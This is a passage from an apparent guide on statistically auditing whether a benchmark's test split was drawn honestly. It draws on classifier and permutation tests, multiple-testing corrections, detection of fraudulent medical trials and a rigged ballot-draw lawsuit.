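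The choice of classifier determines what the method can detect. In simulations, logistic regression without combinations of features could not distinguish two groups that differed only in their correlations. A nearest-neighbour classifier, tested on the same items it trained on, finds each item's copy and scores 100 per cent after every shuffle, so it can never detect anything. Unequal parts cause a similar problem. With 800 training and 200 test questions, a classifier can label everything "training" and be right 80 per cent of the time, whoever made the split. The auditor should use AUC or give the two parts equal weight.

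Testing with classifier accuracy also wastes information. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2016) calculates that a test based on a simple linear classifier needs at least 6.3 times as much data as a direct test of the difference in averages to reach the same power (the probability of detecting a real difference). This figure applies to large samples in which half the data trains the classifier and half tests it. A more flexible classifier may not help, because it needs more training data, which leaves less for the test (*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, 2016).

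Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared detection methods on images they had altered in various ways. With 200 test images, the classifier method detected 28 per cent of the changes. The best alternative ran a separate test on each output of an existing image classifier and detected 51 per cent. With 10,000 test images, the figures were 67 and 79 per cent.

### Why the targeted count has more power

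Every feature adds random variation to a general statistic, even if the insider did not interfere with that feature. As *A Two-stage Inference Procedure for Sample Local Average Treatment Effects* (2024) notes for random assignment, the Mahalanobis distance (squared and scaled by the group sizes) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. Its average on honest draws therefore equals the number of features. A shortage of 16 hard questions adds about 7.6 whether there is one feature or fifty, which is easy to notice against an average of 1 but hard to notice against an average of 50.

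Suppose an insider's interference lowers the average number of hard questions from 60 to 44 and affects other features only through their link with difficulty. With a 5 per cent rate of false alarms, the chances of detection are roughly:

| Statistic | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Count of hard questions, looking only for a shortage | 87 per cent |
| Mahalanobis distance over 10 features | 41 per cent |
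| Mahalanobis distance over 50 features | 19 per cent |

Rabanser and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles this kind of tampering. They removed between a tenth and all of the images in one of ten classes, then applied their best general method. It detected the removal in 7 per cent of trials with 200 test images and in 70 per cent with 10,000. If the insider had removed the whole class, an auditor who counted its images in a sample of 200 would find none instead of about 20, which almost never happens by chance.

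The targeted count is better than a general statistic only if the auditor has guessed the motive correctly. It makes sense to use the targeted count as the main test and the general statistic as a secondary check for interference that nobody thought of.

### Redrawing by the wrong procedure

A p-value can be badly wrong if the redraws don't follow the evaluator's real procedure. Suppose the 1,000 questions belong to 200 reading passages with five questions each, and the 300 hard questions make up 60 whole passages. The evaluator draws 40 passages, and the test set contains 45 hard questions. The p-value is 0.0055 if the auditor redraws single questions, but 0.17 if the auditor redraws whole passages, as the evaluator did. Drawing whole passages makes the count of hard questions far more variable, so a count 15 below the expected 60 is not unusual.

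Rabanser and colleagues tested MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used as a benchmark since the 1990s, and found that its training and test sets differ. For images of the digit six, the p-value was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and they concluded that the split was not an ordinary random draw of images. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, later traced each image to its writer. The creators of MNIST had split the students' digits by writer, with 250 students in each set. About half of the test images come from students, and the other 4,999 are consecutive images by only 48 Census Bureau employees. According to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025), no writer appears in both sets. This avoids the problem with the brain recordings, where the same people appeared in both. The tiny p-value shows that the images were not assigned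 individually at random, and the creators never claimed in their description that they were.

The effect of grouping varies widely between benchmarks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared the standard errors of language models' scores with and without allowing for related questions. Allowing for them made the standard error 3.05 times larger on DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, but only 1.10 times larger on RACE-H, another reading benchmark. An auditor therefore can't apply a standard allowance for grouping and has to redraw the actual groups.

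Ignoring stratification can hide manipulation as well as suggest it. Suppose half the pool is mathematics, with 270 hard questions, and the other half is general knowledge, with 30. The evaluator announces a draw of 100 questions from each half. The expected number of hard questions is still 60, but the standard deviation falls from 5.8 to 4.9 because every test set contains the same number of mathematics questions. A test set with 44 hard questions has a p-value below 0.001 under this procedure. An auditor who redraws from the whole pool will get a larger p-value and understate the evidence of manipulation.

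Shuffling the wrong way can reverse a test's result. Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov tested data on American students at two-year and four-year colleges, whom researchers had matched into groups of similar people. The students at the two kinds of college looked more alike than expected by chance when shuffled across all groups, but less alike than expected when shuffled only within their groups.

### Choosing the statistic late and testing many features

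The p-value of 0.0032 is correct only if the auditor decided to count hard questions before looking at the published test set. An auditor who first browses the test set and then tests whatever looks odd will find something odd in many honest splits. The auditor should write down the statistic, its direction and the definition of "hard" in advance, with a date that others can check. For the classifier method, Gagnon-Bartsch and Shem-Tov suggest always running both logistic regression and a random forest and reporting both results, so that nobody can try several classifiers and report only the most convenient result.

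Openly testing many features creates the same problem. If an auditor tests 20 unrelated features of an honest split at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to 0.05/20 = 0.0025. The result for the 44 hard questions, with a p-value of 0.0032, is therefore significant if difficulty was the only feature the auditor planned to test, but not if it had the lowest p-value of 20 features tested.

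Other corrections are less strict. Suppose the three smallest of the 20 p-values are 0.0020, 0.0026 and 0.0032, and the rest are above 0.05.

| Method | Thresholds for the three smallest p-values | Features flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.0025 for each | 1 |
| Holm | 0.0025, 0.00263, 0.00278 | 2 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 0.0025, 0.0050, 0.0075 | 3 |

Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by 20, the next with 0.05 divided by 19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Like Bonferroni, it keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5 per cent or less, so simplicity is the only reason to prefer Bonferroni. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged features. It suits deciding what to investigate next, but an auditor who wants to state that the draw was not random should use Holm.

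All three methods need a complete count of the tests. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies its corrections to every comparison in the analysis, including those that a user might prefer to leave out. An auditor should do the same and list the tests that found nothing. In the MNIST case, Rabanser and colleagues used a threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵, roughly 0.05 divided by the 784 pixels of an image. But they chose the sixes after a classifier flagged them, and could have ended up examining any of the ten digits. Dividing the threshold by ten to account for this gives 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, and their result is still far below that.

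*Ensembling Shift Detectors* (2021) notes that correlated features make the Bonferroni correction conservative, which reduces the test's power. A permutation test can avoid most of this loss. For each redraw, the auditor computes all 20 p-values and records the smallest, then checks how often this value is at least as low as the published split's smallest p-value. Correlations between features affect the redraws in the same way as the published split, so they need no separate adjustment. A test needs at least 399 redraws to reach a threshold of 0.0025.

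### Splits that are too well balanced

An auditor who looks only for large differences will miss a split that resembles the pool too closely. Simple random drawing leaves some imbalance in nearly every feature. Over ten features, the Mahalanobis distance averages 10 on honest draws and falls below 2 in about 0.4 per cent of them. A distance of 2 is therefore about as unusual as 44 hard questions. Testing for both extremes creates two chances of a false alarm, which the auditor has to allow for, perhaps by using a threshold of 0.025 at each end. John Carlisle's checks of medical trials also look for groups that are too similar.

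The innocent explanation is usually a design, such as stratification or rerandomisation, that the evaluator used and perhaps forgot to mention. *Fast Rerandomization for Balancing Covariates in Randomized Experiments* (2026) traces rerandomisation to a 2012 proposal by Morgan and Rubin. The experimenter sets a limit for the Mahalanobis distance in advance and redraws the split until the distance is below it. If the evaluator announced such a rule, the auditor also discards any of their own redraws that exceed the limit, and the published split will then look normal.

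If the evaluator announced a single simple draw, excessive balance shows that the split was made some other way. Somebody may have assembled the test set by hand to make it look representative, or redrawn it until a summary table looked reassuring. Either way, that person could have favoured a model in some respect that the table does not cover.

### What a non-significant result leaves possible

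A p-value above 0.05 does not show that the draw was honest. Branson points out that any test of balance may fail to reject randomness either because the assignment was random or because the test is too weak to detect that it was not.

For the running example, the auditor can calculate how weak the test is. At the 5 per cent level, it raises an alarm if the test set contains 50 or fewer hard questions. Suppose an insider makes an honest draw and then swaps some of its hard questions for easy ones:

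| Questions swapped | Gain in expected score (percentage points) | Chance that the test raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 per cent |
| 5 | 1.25 | 22 per cent |
| 10 | 2.5 | 54 per cent |
| 15 | 3.75 | 83 per cent |
| 20 | 5 | 96 per cent |

An insider who settles for a gain of about one percentage point will escape detection nearly four times out of five, and a gain of that size can decide which of two models ranks first. An insider who can see the count before publishing will escape every time by stopping at 51. An insider who searches over seeds also often escapes, because they can discard any split that looks suspicious.

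The auditor can also work backwards from the published count. Suppose the test set contains 55 hard questions, which gives an unremarkable p-value of 0.22. About one honest draw in 19 contains 70 or more hard questions, so the insider could have started with 70 and swapped 15 of them for easier ones. The result therefore doesn't rule out tampering worth 3.75 points. Rerunning the split would reveal the tampering, whatever the p-value.

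Manipulation is even harder to detect in small test sets. If 11 of 50 questions drawn from the same pool were hard, the share would be 22 per cent, the same as 44 out of 200, but the p-value would be about 0.13. When a test finds no significant shortage, the auditor should therefore report both the p-value and how large a shortage the test could reliably have detected.

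## What checks of medical trials show about false alarms and missed cases

Medicine has the longest record of testing whether an assignment was random. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, so the treatment groups should differ at the start only by luck. Statisticians and journal editors have checked thousands of trials for groups that differ too much or too little. In some cases, someone then examined the trial's records and found out what had happened. Auditors can use those cases to get some idea of how often a suspicious p-value has an innocent cause and how often a bad trial passes the test.

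### How trial staff get round random assignment

A random list of assignments gives no protection if the doctor who enrols patients can see what comes next. If the next place is in the new-treatment group, a doctor who believes in that treatment can fill it with a healthy patient and keep a frail one for the control group.

Schulz (1995), in *Subverting Randomization in Controlled Trials*, collected anonymous accounts of people working out assignments in advance from more than 20 workshops for junior doctors and medical school staff. At each workshop, more than half of the participants described at least one case in which they or a colleague had done this. This is not a rate per trial, because some participants had taken part in more than ten trials.

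Most of the tricks were simple. Staff read allocation lists on a bulletin board, held envelopes up to a lightbulb, or opened unnumbered envelopes until they found the treatment they wanted. Some took opaque envelopes to a very bright lamp in the radiology department. One doctor who had failed to work out the allocation scheme helped a colleague he found searching the lead investigator's files for the list.

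Few of these people seem to have wanted to falsify a result. One wanted practice at a particular operation. In a case from *Planning a clinical research study*, junior doctors read the envelopes to avoid bothering their seniors late at night with the more involved treatment. Schulz also heard of a pharmacy that ran out of one drug over a weekend and gave every new patient the other. The effect on results can still be large. In an earlier analysis of 250 trials, Schulz and co-authors found that trials with poorly hidden assignments exaggerated the odds ratio, a measure of the treatment's effect, by 30 to 40 per cent on average.

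The remedy is allocation concealment. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, describes this as keeping patients and recruiters from learning the next assignment until it is irreversible. Many trials now use a central telephone or web service that gives the assignment only after the doctor has registered the patient. Even so, Schulz heard of doctors who rang the central number and obtained several upcoming assignments at once. Staff can also predict assignments if the trial balances its groups within small blocks of fixed size, because the earlier assignments in a block determine the last ones. Schulz therefore recommends varying the block size at random.

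Kennedy, Torgerson and colleagues (2017), in *Subversion of allocation concealment in a randomised controlled trial*, provide a rare documented case, from a trial of hernia surgery in Britain and Ireland. The new operation probably needed a longer anaesthetic, which gave surgeons a reason to keep older patients out of it. The trial began with numbered, sealed envelopes. Among the first 327 patients, the median age was 59 in the new-operation group and 63 in the control group. The gap looks small, but it came almost entirely from three surgeons:

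| Surgeon | Median age, new operation | Median age, control |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57 | 72 |
| 4 | 33 | 69 |
| 5 | 47 | 72 |

The envelope records also suggested manipulation. One surgeon never used envelopes 3, 11 and 16, and used envelopes 14, 18, 20, 24, 22 and 23, in that order, for patients 15 to 20. The trial team left the three surgeons' results out of the final analysis.

The age gap disappeared when the trial moved to central telephone assignment, but this may not be due to telephone assignment alone, because the new system also deliberately balanced the groups by age. How the team found the problem is more useful to an auditor. They had a possible motive in mind, chose a variable that matched it, broke the result down by the person with access, and then checked the envelope numbers.

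An auditor who tests baseline variables, the characteristics that researchers record before treatment, is checking whether the assignment was random. Statisticians usually advise against such tests, but their advice assumes that the assignment was random, in which case any difference is due to luck. Schulz (2002) calls the tests superfluous, and potentially harmful if they lead investigators to hide an imbalance.

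### Carlisle's method

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist in Torquay, England, turned baseline tests into a tool for screening published trials. According to NPR's *Errors Trigger Retraction Of Study On Mediterranean Diet's Heart Benefits* (2018), he had written to a journal to complain about Yoshitaka Fujii, a researcher whose data many colleagues distrusted, and the editor told him to prove it. Carlisle analysed more than 160 of Fujii's trials and reported in 2012 that honest randomisation was extremely unlikely to have produced their data. Fujii eventually had 183 papers retracted, a record.

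The first version of the method had a flaw. *Calculating the probability of random sampling for continuous variables* (2015) reports that simulations cast doubt on its formula, and corrects it. The later version works as follows:

1. Take the average, the standard deviation and the group sizes for each continuous variable, such as age or height, from the trial's baseline table.
2. Compute a p-value for the difference between the groups on each variable. Carlisle does this in more than one way, including by simulation, and keeps the p-value closest to 0.5, which is the least suspicious.
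3. Convert each p-value to a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve.
4. Add the z-scores and divide by the square root of the number of variables.
5. Convert the result back into a single p-value for the trial.

If the randomisation was honest, each variable's p-value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Several values near 0 mean the groups differ too much, and several near 1 mean they are too alike. *Exploring John Carlisle's "bombshell" article about fabricated data in RCTs* (Brown, 2017) gives the example of five variables with individually unremarkable p-values of 0.95, 0.84, 0.43, 0.75 and 0.92. Their z-scores add up to about 4.54, and dividing by the square root of 5 gives 2.03, so the probability of groups at least this alike under honest randomisation is 0.021. Adding five more variables with p-values between 0.78 and 0.87 lowers that probability to 0.0018.

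The method can catch forgers because they tend to make each pair of averages look reassuringly similar, without considering what p-values those averages imply.

### What the 2017 study flagged

In *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017), Carlisle applied the method to 72,261 averages of 29,789 variables in 5,087 trials that eight journals published between 2000 and 2015. Of the 5,015 unretracted trials, 15.2 per cent had a p-value within 0.05 of 0 or 1, compared with an expected 10 per cent. Of the 72 retracted trials, 43 per cent did.

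Carlisle then set a threshold of one in 10,000. Chance alone should produce about one such trial in a set of this size, even if the threshold applies separately at each end of the distribution. The method flagged 90 trials, of which eight had already been retracted and 82 had not. Retraction Watch first reported 98 flagged trials, 16 of them retracted, and later corrected the total to 95. Its figures still differ from those in the study's abstract.

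The threshold missed 64 of the 72 retracted trials. This count overstates the method's weakness, because journals also retract trials for reasons that don't affect the baseline data, such as missing ethical approval. But seven of the eight retracted trials it caught were by Fujii, whose work Carlisle had used to develop the approach. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of such methods in psychology, warns that many of them began with a case people already suspected and may not work as well on other cases.

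Follow-up explained only some of the 90 cases. By July 2019, according to Scientific American's *How a Data Detective Exposed Suspicious Medical Trials*, journals had retracted at least 10 of the papers and corrected six. The editor and the statistical consultant of *Anesthesiology*, which had published 12 of the flagged papers, called the study "ethically questionable" and objected that the method could raise false alarms. The journal later corrected one of the 12 because two of its tables had systematically wrong p-values, which the paper's authors could not recalculate because they had lost the original data. Most of the other flagged trials have neither a public explanation nor a finding against them, so nobody can calculate the method's false alarm rate from this study.

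### PREDIMED

The best-known trial on Carlisle's list was PREDIMED, a Spanish study of the Mediterranean diet. The investigators assigned 7,447 people at high risk of heart disease to a Mediterranean diet with extra olive oil, a Mediterranean diet with extra nuts, or advice to eat less fat. In 2013 they reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the Mediterranean diets cut heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by about 30 per cent.

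Carlisle's p-value for the trial was below 10⁻²¹, while the journal's threshold for an investigation was 0.01. When the lead author, Miguel Ángel Martínez González, saw the analysis, he audited the trial and soon found problems. There were three:

- When a second member of a household joined, the investigators gave that person the same diet as the first. Gelman (2018) quotes a figure of 425 such participants.
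- At one of the 11 sites, the local investigator assigned whole clinics to a diet instead of individual patients, which affected 467 people. NPR reports that an entire village received the same diet and that the local investigator did not tell the others.
- Another site, which enrolled nearly 600 people according to Wiki Journal Club, seems to have used its randomisation tables inconsistently.

People who share a household or a village tend to be similar, so assigning them together makes the trial groups differ more than assigning them individually would. Drawing whole reading passages had the same effect in the running example.

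In June 2018 the journal retracted the paper and published a new version by the same team, *Primary prevention of cardiovascular disease with a Mediterranean diet* (Estruch Riba, Ros Rahola and colleagues, 2018). The researchers no longer assumed that everyone had been assigned at random. They estimated that the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths was 31 per cent lower with olive oil and 28 per cent lower with nuts than in the control group. The results were similar when they left out 1,588 participants whose assignment was known or suspected to have broken the protocol. They softened their conclusion from saying that the diet prevents disease to saying that people on it had fewer heart attacks and strokes.

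No one showed that the data were invented. The p-value below 10⁻²¹ revealed a real fault in the randomisation, but its extreme size was not evidence of dishonesty. Gelman could not tell from the outside whether to suspect fraud, incompetence or something in between, such as researchers who noticed a problem and thought it too small to mention. Wiki Journal Club's account supports that last possibility for the households, since it states that the researchers knew about them and left them out of the original paper.

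Agarwal and Ioannidis (2019), in *PREDIMED trial of Mediterranean diet*, argue that the faults may not fully explain the trial's odd baseline figures. They also found that papers from the trial contradict each other. Three of the papers separately report deaths from cardiovascular disease, cancer and other causes, which add up to 370, but the original paper reported 348 deaths in total over the same period. They want independent researchers to audit the raw records because the people who found the faults had also run the trial.

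### Innocent reasons for a flag

Brown checked three trials that ranked high on Carlisle's *New England Journal of Medicine* list and found a possible innocent explanation for each.

In a hepatitis trial, one of the three baseline variables was the sum of the other two, so the method counted the same difference twice. Without the sum, the p-value rose from 0.00002 to 0.001. In an epilepsy trial, one group's average IQ was 92.0, far from what its score on a second IQ test suggested. Replacing 92.0 with 103.0 reproduced the paper's p-value of 0.07, which suggests a typing error, although Brown had no direct evidence of one. The third paper, on psoriasis, seems to have labelled standard deviations as standard errors. A standard error measures the uncertainty of an average and is much smaller than the standard deviation in all but tiny groups. Carlisle assumed the label was correct and converted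 the figures, which implied that patients' ages had a standard deviation of about 80 years. When the figures were treated as standard deviations, which they probably were, the p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.79.

*Fishing for fakes with Fisher*, by the statistician Stephen Senn, raises broader objections. The first is that step 4 treats the variables as independent when many are not. Tall people tend to weigh more, so if chance puts more tall people in one group, the groups will differ in both height and weight. If chance balances height well, weight will probably look well balanced too. Trials with correlated variables therefore produce extreme results at both ends more often than the method assumes.

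Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, calculated how correlation between baseline variables affects a test for groups that are too alike. They set the test to raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest trials when the variables are independent. If every pair of variables has a correlation of 0.5, the false alarm rate rises to 15 per cent with 10 variables and 54 per cent with 100.

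Proschan and Shaw suggest repeating the test under an unrealistically high correlation between baseline variables and investigating only if the result is still unusual. Their example is one of Fujii's studies, on 24 dogs in three groups, with eight baseline variables. Comparing two of the groups gives a p-value of about 0.00001 if the variables are independent and 0.0055 if every pair has a correlation of 0.9. They consider that enough to justify an investigation. Perfect correlation would raise the p-value to 0.14, but no real experiment would have that. The study also reported some blood pressures only as whole numbers, which can make similar averages look identical, so even 0.0055 may exaggerate the evidence.

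Senn also objects that few trials use simple randomisation. Many balance the groups within hospitals or by characteristics such as age, so the groups can look suspiciously alike, as the parts of a stratified split can. Published trials may also be unrepresentative, because journals prefer positive results and a lucky imbalance at the start can help to produce one.

Carlisle replied under Senn's article that he had listed correlation and blocked designs among the possible causes, but could not adjust for them without data on individual patients. He wrote that when data differ from a model by more than chance allows, the default assumption should be that the model is wrong. He thought wrong assumptions probably explained most of the difference, honest errors a small part, and fabrication perhaps a tiny part. Senn answered that they disagreed on little, but he saw no need to combine the variables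 at all.

Testing each variable separately would avoid the problem of correlation, but it would lose the method's main advantage, which is the ability to detect when ten variables are each slightly suspicious. An auditor who has the whole pool of questions can keep that advantage by using a permutation test, which accounts for correlations.

### Barnett's automated test

*Automated detection of over- and under-dispersion in baseline tables* (Barnett, 2023) describes a program meant to reduce these false alarms. For each row of a baseline table, the program divides the difference between the groups by its standard error. It then estimates whether these values vary more or less across the table than random assignment would allow. The program starts with even odds that a trial is abnormal and flags the trial if the estimated probability rises above 0.95. Even odds are far too pessimistic for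 ordinary trials, so this estimate is not the actual probability that something is wrong.

Barnett compared the program with a test of whether a table's p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be after honest randomisation. Each row below comes from 500 simulated trials.

| Simulated data | Flagged by the even-spread test | Flagged by Barnett's program |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, little rounding | 6 per cent | 0 per cent |
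| Honest, strongly correlated variables | 6 per cent | 11 per cent |
| Honest, heavy rounding | 21 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Honest, small groups and yes/no variables | 32 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Honest, skewed variables | 44 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Groups made too different | 75 per cent | 84 per cent |
| Groups made too alike | 95 per cent | 16 per cent |

Skewed variables, such as length of hospital stay, have a few very large values. They make the even-spread test unreliable because it assumes a bell curve. The program handles them much better, but it misses 84 per cent of the trials whose groups are too alike, even though half of the averages and percentages in those trials were exact copies. This is a serious weakness because forgers often make groups too similar. It takes many rows of small differences to show that groups are too alike, whereas a single row can show that they are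 too different.

*Testing baseline tables in trials for signs of fraud* (Barnett, 2025) claims that the program's main advantage is that it can use percentages as well as averages. In a sample of over 2,000 trials, more than half of the figures were percentages. Other researchers had applied Carlisle's approach to percentages, but Daniel Tausk showed with simulated trials that this produces false alarms, because p-values for yes/no variables are not evenly spread.

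The program did less well on real tables. Of 2,245 published trials, it flagged 18.3 per cent as too different and 3.6 per cent as too alike. Many of the most extreme cases arose because the program misread the table, for instance by taking "15,170 (7,213)" as three numbers. One paper gave a standard deviation of zero for height, which would mean that all the patients were equally tall. Another had matched its groups by age and sex instead of randomising them. Barnett concluded that screening every trial automatically would be difficult, but that the program could help with targeted checks of suspected trials or authors. Some flagged trials did have strikingly similar groups, but the program does not distinguish fraud from error.

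### How much more patient data reveals

From 2017 Carlisle, by then an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, also asked some authors for individual patient data, a spreadsheet with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) covers 526 trials submitted over about three years. He found false data in 6 of the 373 trials without a spreadsheet (2 per cent) and in 67 of the 153 with one (44 per cent). He judged 26 per cent of the trials with spreadsheets to be "zombies", meaning that false data fatally flawed them.

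The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because Carlisle at first asked for spreadsheets only when a trial looked suspicious. From early 2019 the journal routinely requested them for trials from the seven countries that submitted the most papers, and Carlisle still found false data in 59 of the 137 trials with spreadsheets (43 per cent). Suspicion about individual trials therefore cannot explain most of the difference, though the choice of countries may explain part of it.

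Carlisle's "false" category is also broad. It includes impossible values, wrong calculations and copied data, and it covers incompetence as well as fabrication. Carlisle admits that the verdicts are one person's opinion. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* nevertheless reports the 26 per cent as trials with fabricated data.

In the same study, an editor who requested spreadsheets only after seeing a suspicious baseline table would have missed about five in six of the trials with false data. Only 12 of those 73 trials had a baseline p-value of 0.01 or less. In total, 25 trials met that threshold, where chance would produce about five, and roughly half of the 25 contained no false data that Carlisle could find.

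A typical paper gave 10 averages to check (five baseline variables in each of two groups), while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells. Carlisle looked for repeated sequences within columns, copied blocks of rows and last digits that occurred too often. In one spreadsheet, he could see copied segments only after sorting the 536 rows by age, height and weight. Three submissions from the same authors shared some patients, with details such as age or weight changed.

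Raw data can also help distinguish between explanations. In *Are these data real?* (2005), Al-Marzouki, Evans and colleagues examined a trial of a fruit and vegetable diet in 831 heart patients. Referees for the *BMJ* had noticed inconsistent p-values, and the trial's first author supplied the data on handwritten sheets. For comparison, Al-Marzouki and colleagues applied the same tests to data from 838 patients in a drug trial that nobody doubted.

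In the diet trial, the groups' averages differed significantly on 10 of 22 baseline variables, and their variances, which measure spread, differed on 16. For height, the averages were almost the same, at 165.1 and 165.3 centimetres, but the standard deviations were 6.9 and 3.9, a difference with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁶. Carlisle's method would not have flagged height, because it uses standard deviations only to judge the averages. The patterns of last digits in the measurements also differed between the groups for 14 variables. The drug trial showed no significant differences in averages, variances or last digits, although only five variables were available.

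Al-Marzouki and colleagues then considered whether subverted randomisation of real patients could explain the result. Doctors steering patients towards one group would have used things they could see at recruitment, such as weight or blood pressure. The averages for those variables hardly differed, while those for carotene and fibre intake differed greatly. Steering would also tend to change the averages but not the spread. Different staff might have recorded the two groups and rounded numbers differently, but this would have changed the averages and spreads only slightly. Al-Marzouki and colleagues concluded that somebody had fabricated or falsified the data.

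For an evaluation split, the equivalent of a baseline table is a developer's summary, such as the number of questions per subject and their average length, while the full pool and test set, with identifiers, text, answer keys and the model's answers, correspond to patient data. An auditor with only the summary can count hard questions, but cannot find 15 questions that appear twice or an answer changed after the draw. The auditor should ask for the full files at the start, whether or not the summary looks suspicious.

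Checking trial data takes time and can fail. Carlisle spent more than 24 hours on one spreadsheet. In another, he noticed repeated sequences only at the paper's fourth revision, and the authors then explained that a medical student had made the numbers up. Authors can also supply new data after learning what an editor objected to. Scientific American describes a South Korean trial in which Carlisle found discrepancies between the patient data and the summary figures. The journal considering the paper rejected it, and the authors then submitted it to *Anaesthesia* with different patient data. Carlisle caught the change only because he recognised the paper. An auditor who copies and hashes the files before raising any objection can detect such a replacement by comparing the two versions.

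## Testing a series of draws made by the same people

An insider who takes a small advantage from every draw can pass each test of a single split, but the advantages add up. In the running example, an insider who swaps five hard questions for easy ones has a 22 per cent chance of setting off the alarm. Suppose a team does this in ten splits, each from its own pool of 1,000 questions. The team's test sets will contain about 550 hard questions in total, compared with an average of 600 for honest draws. This shortfall is ten times that of one split, but the standard deviation of the total is only √10 times as large, about 18, so an auditor who tests the total will catch the team about 86 per cent of the time.

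Testing a series also exposes an insider who always stops at 51 hard questions, just above the threshold for a single split. Ten such test sets contain 510 hard questions, and fewer than one honest series in a million would contain so few.

Ten splits count as ten draws only if each uses fresh randomness. If a team uses seed 42 on ten pools of the same length and sorts every pool the same way, one unlucky selection may recur in all ten splits.

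### Mochary v. Caputo

In Essex County, New Jersey, the county clerk draws lots to decide which party gets Line A, the top line of the ballot, which politicians prefer. Nicholas Caputo, a registered Democrat, had been clerk for 24 years when he held the draw on 13 August 1984. According to the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Mochary v. Caputo* (1985), he put paper slips with the parties' names into capsules, shook them in a box and drew the Democrats first. Republicans who attended said they could not see in detail how he filled the capsules, because he stood at a desk behind a glass partition and turned his body. By their count, the Democrats had now come first in 40 of the last 41 draws. Mary Mochary, the Republican candidate for the US Senate, and others sued to have the draw set aside.

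If both parties have an even chance, 41 draws can turn out in 2⁴¹ equally likely ways. The Democrats come first every time in one of these, and all but once in 41 of them. The probability of at least 40 Democratic results is therefore

(41 + 1)/2⁴¹ = 42/2,199,023,255,552, or about 1 in 52 billion.

Neither side had offered evidence of the odds. At the hearing, the judges suggested that the odds were below 1 in 50 billion, and the Republicans agreed.

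The defence preferred a narrower count, which started in 1968, when capsules replaced paper cards, and left out three years in which deputies had made the draw. Caputo had made the remaining 14 draws himself, and the Democrats had come first in all of them. The probability of that happening by chance is 1/2¹⁴, or 1 in 16,384. It is sensible to limit the count to one person using one kind of equipment. Doing so discards almost two-thirds of the draws, but the result is still hard to attribute to luck.

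The full record contains only one Republican result, so the deputies' draws, like Caputo's, almost all went to the Democrats. An auditor would therefore examine the capsules and whoever prepared them, as well as Caputo. David Wildstein, one of the plaintiffs, suspected that Caputo had frozen a capsule or marked it with a fingernail. In *Ballot Draw Day*, Wildstein (2026) adds that Caputo's deputy later drew the Democrats first too, and admits he still does not know how either of them did it.

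The court wrote that few reasonable people would accept blind chance as the explanation, but it let the draw stand. The trial court had found no evidence of fraud, and as far as the evidence showed, Caputo had followed the legal procedure. The election was over by the time the Supreme Court ruled. The judges said the result would undoubtedly have been different if the dispute had reached a court in time for a remedy, and they told the parties to settle such matters before future draws.

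Caputo had already agreed to replace the tiny capsules. The court listed six further steps:

- Put the open capsules on view for a reasonable time before the draw.
- Remove any barrier between the clerk and the witnesses, apart from the table.
- Hold the draw close enough for witnesses to see everything.
- Show the separate capsule pieces and assemble them in plain view.
- Show the slip from the losing capsule as well as the winning one.
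- Face the witnesses throughout.

The fifth step would expose a clerk who put the same party's name in both capsules. The court also suggested a written agreement on the details or a non-partisan monitor, but left all of this to the clerk's judgement.

Justice Clifford agreed that the draw should stand, partly because the Republicans had watched it without objecting. But he wanted the larger capsules and all six steps to be mandatory, as part of any voter's legal right to witness the draw. He feared that leaving them as suggestions would encourage further abuse. He would not have given witnesses a right to touch the capsules, because handling by others could create as much suspicion as it removed. He did encourage clerks to allow it where practical.

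### The 2023 complaint

The same county was back in court 38 years later. Michael Byrne, a Republican candidate for the state senate, complained that the Democratic clerk, Christopher Durkin, had drawn the Democrats first 18 times in a row. The probability of that is 1 in 262,144. InsiderNJ's *Byrne will Witness and Document the 2024 Line A Drawing* (2024) reports that Byrne counted 18 draws in 17 years, while the local reporter Elliott gives 17 straight years, which would double the probability.

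On the morning of the draw, Byrne asked Judge Robert Gardner to stop it. He wanted a non-partisan monitor, time to inspect the equipment and a close view, much as the Supreme Court had recommended. Raw Story's *Republican sues over ‘statistical impossibility’ of NJ Democrats’ winning streak* reports that Gardner refused, and that Durkin drew the Republicans first that afternoon. Byrne, still suspicious, said in a statement to the court that Durkin had told him beforehand that he would be happy with the process, and had then searched for about ten seconds before taking out a capsule. Durkin replied that the draws were open to the public and that each was separate from the one before.

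No court ruled on whether manipulation caused the streak. Gothamist's *It's hard to tell the 'county line' is gone* (2024) reports that the judge dismissed the case because Byrne and his lawyer stopped pursuing it. The lawyer said the judge had found no proof of fraud.

A dispute over a single draw in the same county ended differently. In 2024 the lawyer Scott Salmon accused officials in the city of Orange of snipping a corner off paper slips so they could recognise the names. *New ballot draw in Orange changes order of candidates* (Wildstein, 2024) reports that Gardner found the city clerk had conducted the draw unlawfully. A new draw moved the mayor from first place to third. Salmon alleged a specific method of rigging, and did so before the election, when a redraw could still help.

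### Who chose the period

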